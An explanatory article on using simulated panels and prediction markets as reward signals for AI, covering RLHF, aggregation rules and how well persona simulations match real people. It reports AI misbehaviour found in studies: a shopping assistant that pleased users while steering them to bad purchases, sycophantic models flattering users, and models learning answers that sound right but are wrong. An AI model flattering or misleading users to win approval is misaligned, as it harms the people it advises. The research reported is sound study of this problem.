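# Simulated panels and prediction markets as reward signals for AI: can they approximate human welfare?

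## Why reward an AI with the verdict of a panel or a market?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving its outputs a score, called the reward, and making high-scoring outputs more likely. This works well where a designer can specify exactly what deserves a high score, such as a won game of chess or a correct sum. It is much harder to apply to a system that advises people about their money, health or families. There the designer wants to increase human welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, but no instrument can measure that from a conversation. Developers therefore use a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they actually want. For chatbots, the usual proxy has been the approval of human raters. Researchers have proposed two others: the combined verdict of a panel of simulated people, and the price or profit that a market assigns to the system's output.

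### Policy and reward

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a thermostat to introduce the vocabulary. The thermostat reads the room's temperature and turns a heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that picks "on" or "off" for each temperature. At first the policy is more or less random, and the temperature swings. Over many trials, training shifts the policy towards choices that earned more reward, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

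For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the temperature and the whole reply to the switch. The model itself is the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible reply. The complete reply receives one number as its reward, and training uses that number to make similar replies more or less likely.

The thermostat's designer wanted a room at 70°F and could reward exactly that. Suppose instead that an assistant advises people on loans. A man has an offer of $10,000 over three years at 24 per cent a year, which he would spend on a newer car, and he asks whether to sign. The assistant could reassure him that the payment, about $392 a month, fits his budget. He hopes to hear this and would rate it highest. It could instead suggest that his sister guarantee the loan, which in this invented case halves the interest rate and cuts the payment to about $332. After a year that advice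 leaves him some $720 better off than the reassurance would, but his sister now owes the money if he loses his job. Or it could advise him to borrow $4,000, repair the old car and leave his sister out of it. He would like this answer least, but it may well be the best of the three once her interests count. Any reward for the assistant ranks these replies, and the ranking depends on whether the reward measures his pleasure today, his finances in a year or the position of everyone the loan affects.

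### Learning the reward from people's choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people provide the ranking. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the method that became standard. They used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was better at doing what users asked. They first trained the model to imitate sample answers so that it could follow instructions at all. The feedback stage then had three steps.

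In the first, about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt.

In the second, a reward model learned the comparisons. This is a separate network that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, r. Training adjusts it until the gap between two replies' numbers predicts which one a rater would choose:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

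If the reassuring answer scores 2 and the small-loan answer scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will pick the reassuring answer about 73 per cent of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a high score shows that raters preferred a reply to the alternatives, but not that it helped anyone. Lambert similarly notes that the preferred reply in the data need not be correct, since every reply on offer may have been wrong.

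In the third step the researchers trained the policy against the reward model. The policy wrote replies to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model give to that reply. The second term penalises drift from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This guards against overoptimisation, which is training past the point where increasing the proxy reward still improves the intended outcome. Human judgement enters at this stage only through the reward model.

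The method succeeded by its own measure, which was human preference. Raters preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

A language model can also do the comparing. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), it reads two replies and picks the better one, and its picks train the reward model just as a person's would. The AI company Anthropic introduced the term with Constitutional AI, in which the judging model is also given a written principle to judge by. Much of the appeal is the lower price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a comparison by a leading model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent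 but systematically biased. This matters for panels because adding judges averages out noise but doesn't reduce a bias they all share.

### Where ratings and welfare part

The raters are few. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and because of cost, only one contractor judged most of the comparisons. Any two contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the model to the preferences of these contractors, and to their own because they wrote the instructions, rather than to human values at large. To test whether the result depended on particular contractors, they trained reward models on four-fifths of them. The models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for the contractors they were trained on. The drop is small,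 but both groups had been selected by the same hiring process.

Raters also judge too early to see the effects of a reply. They score the loan advice when the conversation ends, before the first payment is due. Ouyang and colleagues at one point asked contractors to mark replies as potentially harmful, but stopped because the contractors had to guess too much about how people would use the text.

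The best evidence of the harm this does comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained one shopping assistant on feedback reflecting satisfaction at the end of the conversation, and another on feedback from a judge who first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. They then had 200 people each shop with one of the assistants for a product that met an assigned requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Customers of the assistant trained on immediate satisfaction rated it 3.74 out of 5, but lowered the rating to 2.65 after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The study also scored each decision: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for a suitable item at the lowest price. These customers averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing. Customers of the other assistant averaged 0.43, yet their immediate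 rating was practically the same, at 3.69. A developer looking only at ratings from the end of the chat could not have told the harmful assistant from the useful one. The purchases were simulated and the domain was narrow, and a loan differs from a television in many ways. But borrowers wait longer to find out whether they chose well, which ought to make the problem worse.

The trouble in that experiment arose partly because the assistant had the full product specifications and the shopper did not, which economists call information asymmetry. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, argue that RLHF has the same problem. A rater who has less information than the model can express only preferences based on partial knowledge, which may differ from what the same person would want if fully informed. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*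 (2019) adds that quick verdicts also mislead because people are hasty, biased and limited in how much they can calculate. It also points out that a system can mislead people without deliberate deceit. If it learns only from human verdicts, it may have no standard of truth beyond what people call the best answer, and as it becomes more capable, it may get better at producing answers that sound right and are wrong. The gap in knowledge already exists for many tasks. Lambert reports that strong models now write better training answers than most people can supply at scale.

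The sister takes no part in the conversation and has no vote on it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. A system can achieve the first perfectly while harming outsiders, and user ratings seem to encourage this. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI model that either readily endorsed their behaviour or did not. People who got the flattering model rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, were more convinced that they had been in the right, and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. In a companion experiment, where 804 people read about invented quarrels,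 willingness to make amends was 28 per cent lower. The flattering replies, though rated higher, mentioned the other person less often, which may be why they had this effect, but that analysis was exploratory. Both experiments recorded only intentions, and nobody checked who later apologised.

Developers won't detect any of these faults if they test the finished model with the same kind of raters who supplied the training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first applications of RLHF to language models, warned that a good score from the same raters shows that the model has fitted their judgements, but not whether those judgements capture what people care about.

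### Approval, preference and welfare

Much of the literature conflates approval, preference and welfare. Approval is a person's verdict on an answer, such as a thumbs-up for the reassurance about the car. A preference is a ranking of options or outcomes. The same man, asked on a calm day, may well rank being free of debt above owning a newer car. Welfare is what is ultimately good for him, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the word, whether or not he approves of it or has thought to want it.

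Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of, and usually sort the answers into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces this division to Derek Parfit and disputes it. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. Desire theories hold that it goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life better even if they bring no pleasure and the person does not want them.

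Approval is closest to welfare on a desire theory, which holds that a person's life goes well when they get what they want, but even then the two match only loosely. The simplest version counts whatever a person wants at present, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with an adolescent who, in a rage at his mother, wants to shoot himself. More careful versions count desires about a whole life, or the desires a person would have with full information, but a rating at the end of a chat measures neither. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from deeper reasons and values, often on the spot, and that the sum of people's reported preferences may not track their combined welfare. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that developers have replaced values with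 preferences, and applies this criticism to AI feedback as much as to human feedback.

### The two substitutes

A simulated panel is a set of model-generated judges, each standing for a person, a type of person or an independent grader. An aggregation rule, such as an average, turns their verdicts into one reward. For the loan advice, the judges might play the borrower, his sister, a debt counsellor and someone who once defaulted on a similar loan. The panel is meant to include a wider range of perspectives at low cost. Each verdict costs less than a cent, so a hundred simulated judges cost no more than one human comparison. The panel can also include stand-ins for people whom no developer would have hired.

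Simulation does not by itself fix the other faults. Liang and colleagues trained the harmful shopping assistant on the satisfaction of a simulated customer, played by a large language model, and the assistant left the real shoppers who used it worse off. Similarly, a simulated borrower who judges on the spot, knowing only what the real borrower knows, will probably make the same mistake.

A prediction market uses traders' knowledge to forecast a later outcome. Traders buy and sell contracts whose payoff depends on that outcome, such as one that pays $1 if the borrower has missed no payment twelve months from now. A price of 80 cents implies roughly an 80 per cent chance, and a trader who knows better can profit by correcting it. A developer could reward the assistant according to the price or according to the assistant's own trading profit. The market is meant to add an incentive for accuracy,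 because the payoff depends on what happened to the borrower and not on how the advice sounded.

The incentive needs a fact to settle on, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh distinguish cases by whether the truth will become known. If it will, prediction markets can put a value on information, and so can scoring rules, which are formulas that pay a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. Otherwise, somebody has to judge what the information was worth. This can be a rater or a buyer in an information market, where an informed seller earns more for information that is worth more to the buyer. The judge's ignorance is then a problem again. Missed payments leave a record that a contract can refer to, but it is much harder to write a contract on whether the car was worth the strain, or on how the guarantee affected the man's relationship with his sister.

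## How does a simulated panel produce a reward?

A simulated panel replaces the single reward model used in RLHF, and the rest of the training stays the same. The designer must first decide whom the panel members represent and how to build them. These choices can determine which reply wins before anyone has chosen a rule for combining the members' judgments.

### Whom the panel stands for

Some panels represent people who disagree about what is good. Others consist of graders who answer the same factual question, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Suppose three graders check whether the monthly payment on the $10,000 loan is $392, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. A majority of them is right about 90 per cent of the time if they err independently, but only 80 per cent of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

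Designers should treat dissent differently when graders are checking a fact and when they represent different people. Suppose three graders score an answer 7, 7 and 1. If they were checking arithmetic, the 1 is probably a slip, and the designer can ignore it by taking the median. If they represent a borrower, his wife and the sister who would guarantee his loan, the 1 is the sister's and may be the most important score. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, draw a similar distinction. They think it reasonable to treat everyone's preferences as alike when a model summarises an article, because the facts in the article settle what a good summary contains. There is no comparable set of facts to settle whether to raise taxes on the rich.

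The designers of a panel that represents people must also choose which population it represents. This could be the assistant's users, everyone a reply affects, or the residents of a country. A panel drawn only from users would include the borrower but leave out other people the reply affects, such as his sister.

### Building the members

The quickest method is a persona prompt. The designer describes a person to a language model, such as a 34-year-old nurse who once guaranteed her brother's loan, and asks the model to rate the reply as she would. This requires no new data and works for anyone the designer can describe, but the rating depends on what the model has learned about such people.

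A designer with data about real people can fit the simulated panel members to it. Bakker and colleagues did this with a single network that takes a question, one person's opinion in their own words, and a draft statement, and outputs a score for how much that person would agree with the statement. They had each participant rate six statements on a seven-point scale, converted the ratings into pairwise comparisons, and trained the network on them as in RLHF, with the person's opinion as an extra input. Changing the opinion makes the network simulate a different person, so a panel of five needs five opinions but only one network.

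For a factual panel, the designer can instead use graders built on different companies' base models, hoping they will make different mistakes. This does little to make the panel more representative, since models from different companies don't necessarily represent different people.

### Combining the verdicts

Suppose the panel stands for the borrower, his wife and his sister. Answer A advises that the sister guarantee the loan. Answer B advises that she guarantee only its first year. Answer C is to borrow $4,000, repair the old car and leave her out of it. The members give the answers these invented utilities:

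| Answer | Borrower | Wife | Sister | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5.00 | 49 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5.33 | 144 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 125 | 5 |

A wins a majority vote because the borrower and his wife both like it best. B has the highest mean and product, and C has the highest minimum.

A majority vote uses only the order in which each member ranks the answers. If the sister rated A at 3 instead of 1, the result would be the same, so the vote does not reflect how badly A would affect her. The advantage is that the designer does not have to assume that her 4 means the same as the borrower's 4.

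The mean does assume that a point is worth the same to everyone. If the sister is just a cautious scorer and her numbers should be three times as large, C overtakes B, by 8.33 to 8.

Tripling the sister's numbers doesn't change the winner under the product rule, since it triples all three products. Moving the zero point can. Adding 10 to each of her numbers leaves the gaps between them unchanged, but A then wins with 539, against 504 for B and 375 for C. This is a practical problem for reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores have no natural zero. A designer who multiplies such scores has to choose a zero, and that choice may determine the winner.

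Using the minimum requires utility levels to be comparable across members, so that the sister's 4 really is a worse position than the borrower's 5. It also ignores how the other members fare, so an answer worth 7, 7 and 4.9 would lose to C. If the utilities are a model's estimates, the member who appears worst off may only be the one whose utility the model underestimated most.

Bakker and colleagues put the last three rules into one formula from welfare economics. For n members with utilities u₁ to uₙ,

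W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

The number α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the mean, which the researchers call utilitarian. As α approaches 1, it becomes the nth root of the product. As α grows without limit, it approaches the minimum, which they call Rawlsian after John Rawls, the philosopher who argued for the arrangement that is best for the worst-off. In the loan example, B scores highest until α reaches about 3.4, and then C does. Data about the three people can't determine how far the couple's gain should make up for the sister's loss, so the designer decides this by setting α.

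No value of α can help someone who isn't on the panel. Without the sister, the two remaining panelists both give A a 7 and the other answers a 6 and a 5, so A wins under every rule.

### From a score to a change in the model

A developer can use the panel's score to select among replies or to train the model. In selection, the model writes several replies and the system shows the user the one with the highest score. Selection doesn't train the model, and the scores matter only for determining which reply ranks first.

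In reinforcement learning, the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order. One common kind of algorithm compares each reply's reward with the average for that prompt and makes the above-average replies more likely. With the mean as the reward, B is 0.22 above the average of the three answers and the other two are 0.11 below it. The penalty for drifting from the starting model could easily outweigh differences this small. With the minimum as the reward, A is 2.33 below the average, B is 0.67 above it and C is 1.67 above it. Unless the algorithm rescales the rewards, the minimum therefore pushes the policy strongly away from A and partly towards B, even though C scores highest. If the reward is each answer's share of first-choice votes, B gets zero, even though all three members rank it second or better.

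### A policy trained on simulated votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a policy by reinforcement learning on simulated votes and then had real people vote on it. The policy redistributed money in a game. In each of ten rounds, four players received coins and decided how many to pay into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before the policy divided it among them. An equal split would return only 0.4 coins to a player for each coin they paid in, so each player would earn the most by paying in nothing and taking a share of the others' contributions. In most versions, one player also started each round with more coins than the rest, 10 against as few as 2 each.

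The researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. They then adjusted the redistribution policy to win as many of these imitators' votes as possible. New human players tried the policy and a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for more money. The researchers added these games to the data and repeated the cycle.

In the main test, with 2,508 players, the trained policy won 66.2 per cent of the vote against equal division and 60.8 per cent against a rule that paid people in proportion to the coins they put in. It won 54.5 per cent against the strongest alternative, which paid people according to the fraction of their own coins that they contributed, but had no reliable lead over that rule under the greatest inequality. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players to redistribute the coins, paying them £2 for every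 vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63.3 per cent preferred the AI's policy to these human referees.

Another of their comparisons bears on how to build a panel. They trained a second policy the same way, but with simulated players who simply maximised their own winnings instead of the imitators. When the starting coins were unequal, this policy paid the three poorer players and neglected the rich one, which looks like a sure way to win a majority. Real rich players responded by no longer contributing, so the fund shrank and the poorer players lost out too. Across all conditions, 57.2 per cent of 736 players preferred the policy trained on the imitators. The two policies did about equally well when starting coins were equal, so imitating real people mattered when they behaved differently from players who only maximise their winnings.

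This is good evidence that a reward from simulated voters can carry over to real ones. The players' votes were better informed than a rating at the end of a chat, since the players had money at stake and had played ten rounds under each policy. But the game is a very favourable case, because a player could do only one thing, everyone affected had a vote, and the consequences arrived within the hour. The rich player's protection also came less from the vote than from the power to withhold coins. Many people affected by an AI's advice have no such leverage, though some do, such as a sister who can refuse to sign a guarantee.

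### Statements chosen by simulated readers

Bakker and colleagues used their simulated panel only to choose among written statements. They recruited 3,211 people in Britain, in groups of four or five, to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters read a group's opinions and drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on. The reward model estimated how much each person would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest average. The groups then rated the results.

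They preferred these statements more than 70 per cent of the time to statements from the same underlying model when it was only prompted. Most of that gain came from training the writer on drafts that earlier participants had rated as high quality. Adding the panel's selection brought a smaller but statistically reliable improvement. On questions that divided a group, 41 per cent of rounds produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The best statement also beat the best opinion from another member 65 per cent of the time, although those opinions were easier to beat because nobody had written them to find common ground.

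The researchers also tested whether the statements reflected the particular group by leaving out some members' opinions without telling them. Those members agreed with the result less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So agreement depended on whose opinions the system used as well as on how fluently it wrote, and people could not have told from the quality of the text that their opinions had been left out.

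*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor system, the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public debate. Its reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice voting method combines the predicted rankings instead of taking an average. Near-identical drafts do not split the vote under this method, a property called independence of clones. In the loan example, suppose the model wrote two versions of A, and the borrower preferred one and his wife the other. A count of first choices would end in a three-way tie with C, but the Habermas Machine's method would still choose a version of A.

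In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues prefer rankings to averages because averaging rewards exaggeration and assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be weighed against another's, which they consider questionable. The sister could secure C under the mean by declaring utilities of 1, 1 and 7, but the same declaration would gain her nothing under majority vote. The drawback of majority vote is that A, which beats each alternative by two votes to one, wins however much she dislikes it.

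In the full procedure, participants see the leading drafts, rank them themselves, and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to produce a new set. In three cohorts with 1,692 people in total, between 64 and 68 per cent preferred the revised statement to the original. To test whether people favoured revisions just because they had put work into them, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment in which some revised statements came from a version of the system that had not seen the criticisms. Participants ranked those lower. The first statements weighted minority and majority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight.

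In 75 groups, the researchers compared the system with a human mediator, a randomly chosen member who had some training and was promised a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The comparison used only first drafts, without criticism, and outside raters found no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions. The machine's lead was modest, but it took seconds to write a statement while people took minutes, and a training signal has to be produced quickly.

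In a 2026 discussion, the same team credits the simulated election with most of the system's success but identifies a problem. If the reward model predicts some people's rankings less accurately, for instance those of people who write in non-standard English, they are like voters with a confusing ballot, and counting the votes fairly cannot fix the errors. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes. Participants can do this when they are present, but not for a reward computed millions of times during training.

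Overlapping teams at Google DeepMind ran these experiments and Koster's. The two experiments on group statements measured how much people endorsed a statement about public policy, but endorsing a statement about speed limits, for example, does not change anyone's life.

### Does the choice of rule matter in practice?

The choice of rule determines the outcome in the loan example, but it made no detectable difference in the experiment by Bakker and colleagues. They repeated the selection with the mean, the product and the minimum, and neither the average agreement in a group nor the agreement of its least satisfied member reliably changed. They point out that the statements chosen by the mean had already raised both figures. The drafts probably explain the lack of difference, because the rules choose differently only when some option is excellent for most people and bad for a few, and a model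 trained to write conciliatory statements seldom produces one. In about half of the rounds, the group was also not divided at the start. Options that are excellent for most people and bad for a few are likely to be more common in advice about money.

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did find a difference when training on the combined score. Its two parties are the user and the model itself, and neither is a simulated person. Each party's "welfare" is a weighted sum. The user's is half answer quality, and the rest rewards brevity and short reasoning. The model's is 40 per cent answer quality, 20 per cent brevity and 40 per cent reasoning in a prescribed format, in which the model draws up a table of payoffs for both sides and picks the best cell. A larger language model does much of the judging. The reward is the square root of the two welfares multiplied together, which is the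 product rule for a panel of two, so it is zero if either party's welfare is zero.

The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on four different rewards: this one, the plain average of the two welfares, the user's welfare alone and the model's alone. They report that their reward produced the highest "social welfare" on all four sets of tasks, by an average of 7.2 per cent. But they calculated social welfare with the same formula they used as the reward. On mathematics, the average user and model scores were 0.417 and 0.611, and the square root of their product is 0.505, close to the reported social welfare of 0.500. The result shows that training on this formula raised its value more than training on the other rewards did, but not that the product is a better measure of welfare.

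Training on the user's welfare alone raised users' own scores above those from training on the product on three of the four sets, averaging 0.584 against 0.540. Some of the product's gain in social welfare therefore came from giving up some of the user's welfare for brevity and tidy payoff tables. Accuracy on the mathematics problems, which have known answers, is a better argument for the product. Training on it gave 49.8 per cent, compared with 41.9 for the plain average and 45.5 for the user's welfare alone.

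Zhu and colleagues also asked three people to rate replies for satisfaction. The trained model averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a version that had only imitated good examples, and the ratings correlated strongly with the social welfare score. The raters never saw replies from models trained on the rival rewards, so their ratings are not evidence about which rule is best. The ratings also measured approval, which was nearly identical for a harmful assistant and a useful one in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues.

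### From a small group to a simulated public

A panel of five is enough for an experiment, but a general assistant affects millions of people. Tessler and colleagues propose reaching larger numbers in stages. A thousand residents would sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten, and the system would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, which would be easier than checking whether a single summary of a thousand opinions had invented some of them. Tessler and colleagues have not tested the idea, and, as with electoral districts, it can let a minority win. With nine people at three tables, an option that has four supporters can win two tables by two votes to one, and then win overall against the majority's choice.

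Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, went further and proposed simulating the public itself. Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, starts from minipublics, small groups of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, debate it and decide. A reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it could help to write an AI's general principles but could never rule on the millions of individual cases in the training data. The proposal has four steps:

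1. Collect questions on which informed people disagree because of their values, such as how a chatbot should reply to someone who asks about abortion.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record everything. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background text.
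4. For a new question, run many copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them debate, and combine their conclusions.

Leike leaves open how to combine the simulated citizens' views. They could debate until they reach a compromise, or take a ranked vote, which tends to override minorities who care a great deal. They could also use quadratic voting, where each voter has a budget of credits and spends the square of the number of votes cast. If the borrower and his wife each cast one vote for A, using one credit each, the sister could outvote them by casting three votes for C, using nine credits and leaving her fewer for other questions. A designer can prevent simulated voters from trading votes, which real voters would be tempted to do.

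In one use that Leike imagines, a chatbot user who objects to an answer can press a button to start a simulated debate. If the panel sides with the user, the case goes to human reviewers and perhaps into the training data. Simulation would supply cheap provisional verdicts, while people would still make the important decisions. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) is stricter, arguing that language models should stay well clear of formal democratic decisions, though they may help the informal debate around them. A critique of the Habermas Machine in *Communications of the ACM* objects even to that system, in which real people take part, because it turns deliberation into a search for agreeable statements and loses the friction through which people come to understand and respect one another. These objections are strongest where taking part is valuable in itself, and weaker against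 a training reward that would otherwise come from a few dozen contractors, as it did for InstructGPT.

Leike offers no experiment and acknowledges the proposal's weaknesses. Most people would have no part in the process, while the few whose debates train the model would have enormous influence. The model may rely on stereotypes, and nobody is to blame when a decision goes wrong. Hard questions call for well-informed citizens, but education tends to change people's values, so a simulated citizen informed enough to answer may no longer represent the person it imitates.

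Leike considers the closest test of what matters to be whether a simulated minipublic reaches the same decision as a real one on the same question. This test is also the most expensive, because each comparison requires convening a real minipublic. It works only if the simulated backgrounds belong to actual people who can come and deliberate, so it can't test panels with invented citizens, who would make the panel more inclusive than any real assembly.

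## How well does a simulated panel match real people?

A simulated panel could match real people in three respects. Each member might give the same answers as the person it represents. The panel as a whole might show the same range of opinion as the population. Its members might also make their mistakes independently of one another, so that adding members makes the verdict more reliable. A panel can succeed in one respect and fail in another. For example, if a designer shuffled a perfect panel's answers among its members, the range of opinion would stay right, but many members would misrepresent the people they stand for.

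### Predicting one person's answers

The best-known attempt to simulate particular people is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 adults in the United States for two hours each about their lives and views. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript, about 6,500 words, and told it to answer as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, the simulations gave the same answer as the person 69 per cent of the time. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answers only 81 per cent of the time, so the researchers scored the simulations' accuracy as 85 per cent of the participants' own consistency. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology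 scored 71 per cent on that scale.

These figures lack a baseline that ignores the person altogether. Park and colleagues added one in a later version of the study, which used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone was right 59.3 per cent of the time. Simulations based on demographics did only slightly better, at 60.4 per cent. Simulations based on interviews reached 69.4 per cent, and adding the person's answers to other surveys raised this to 72.8 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent for people's own consistency. Detailed information about a person therefore improved predictions on this survey far more than demographics did.

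Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found a much smaller benefit. They built "digital twins" of 1,784 people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They scored answers by closeness, so a twin's answer that was one step off on a seven-point scale counted as 83 per cent accurate. The twins averaged 74.8 per cent, compared with 74.6 for simulations given only demographic information, 73.4 for a model given no information about the person, and 62.9 for random answers. The twins were somewhat better than demographics alone at telling people apart, but both correlations with people's real answers were weak, averaging 0.197 for the twins and 0.145 for demographics.

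Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a simulation can score well on accuracy and still hardly distinguish one person from another. If people rate the idea of guaranteeing a relative's loan at 5 out of 7 on average, predicting 5 for everyone will be close for most people but won't identify a particular sister who would say 1. Ahn and colleagues reanalysed four datasets, including Peng's, to test whether the simulations predicted each person's answers better than the average answer of the other participants did. The average was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. After they subtracted the average answer to each question, the simulations accounted for only 1.8 to 10.8 per cent of the remaining variation between people.

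Some of that variation might be noise that nobody could predict. To find out how much, Ahn and colleagues used a survey that had asked about 2,000 people the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. About 61 per cent of the variation persisted. Most of this was specific to the question rather than from a general habit of giving high or low answers. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but dislike coriander. The simulation recovered about 10 per cent of this question-specific part, compared with 58 per cent for the person's own earlier answer.

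The simulations recovered more on some topics than others. On ten questions about support for policies, they captured question-specific differences that made up 13.4 per cent of the variation between people, but on 29 other questions they captured only 0.4 per cent. Topic may also explain why Park's simulations did so much better, since the interview transcripts contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For the panel on loan advice, a record of the sister's debts and family quarrels would probably be more useful than 500 answers about her personality.

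The simplest personas contain only demographic information. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested them with four language models on the American General Social Survey (GSS) and on World Values Survey respondents from 63 countries. The baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the GSS, the best model only tied with the table. On the World Values Survey, all four models, including the larger ones, scored 11 to 22 percentage points below it.

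| Data and scoring | Simulated person | Simple baseline | Same people asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS, exact answer (Park and colleagues, interviews and surveys) | 72.8% | 59.3% | 79.5% |
| Peng's new studies, closeness (Ahn and colleagues) | 75.8% | 76.9% | not measured |
| Survey asked twice, closeness (Ahn and colleagues) | 72.7% | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| GSS, exact answer (Chen and colleagues, best model) | 58.9% | 58.9% | not measured |
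| World Values Survey, exact answer (Chen and colleagues, best model) | 27.7% | 38.8% | not measured |

Even the interviews did not help the simulations predict what people do with money. Park's participants also played five economic games for real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed people's choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, while guessing the sample's average choice missed by 0.28. Simulated players did stand in successfully for real ones in the redistribution game that Koster and colleagues studied, but those players were networks trained on records of people playing that game. A language model playing a borrower from a description has no such records to learn from.

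### Reproducing the spread of opinion

Some simulated panels don't have to predict each person's views correctly. If the reward is based on the average view of a whole public, only that average has to be correct. A reward that protects minorities also requires the correct spread of views.

Language models are fairly good at predicting how a population divides, particularly when they are asked for percentages. In the American survey, Chen and colleagues found that a model's probabilities for the possible answers nearly matched the real distribution. The match was clearly worse when the model had to pick one answer for each simulated person. A designer who wants to know how the public would split on a reply may therefore get a better estimate by asking the model for percentages than by polling a thousand personas. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) also reports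 good results for predicted distributions. On questions kept out of training, about 4.5 per cent of respondents would have to change their answers for the model's predictions to match the real distributions, compared with 5.1 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics.

Simulated individuals usually vary too little. Peng's twins varied less than the people they stood for on 154 of 164 outcomes. Group membership also predicts simulated people's answers too well. In Chen and colleagues' data, political views account for about 1.5 per cent of the real variation in confidence in banks, but for up to 67 per cent of the variation in a model's answers. Both problems can occur together. If nearly all the simulated conservatives give one answer and nearly all the simulated liberals give another, answers can vary too little overall while politics accounts for too much of the variation that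 remains. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews several studies with a related finding, that simulated people answer too consistently from one question to the next.

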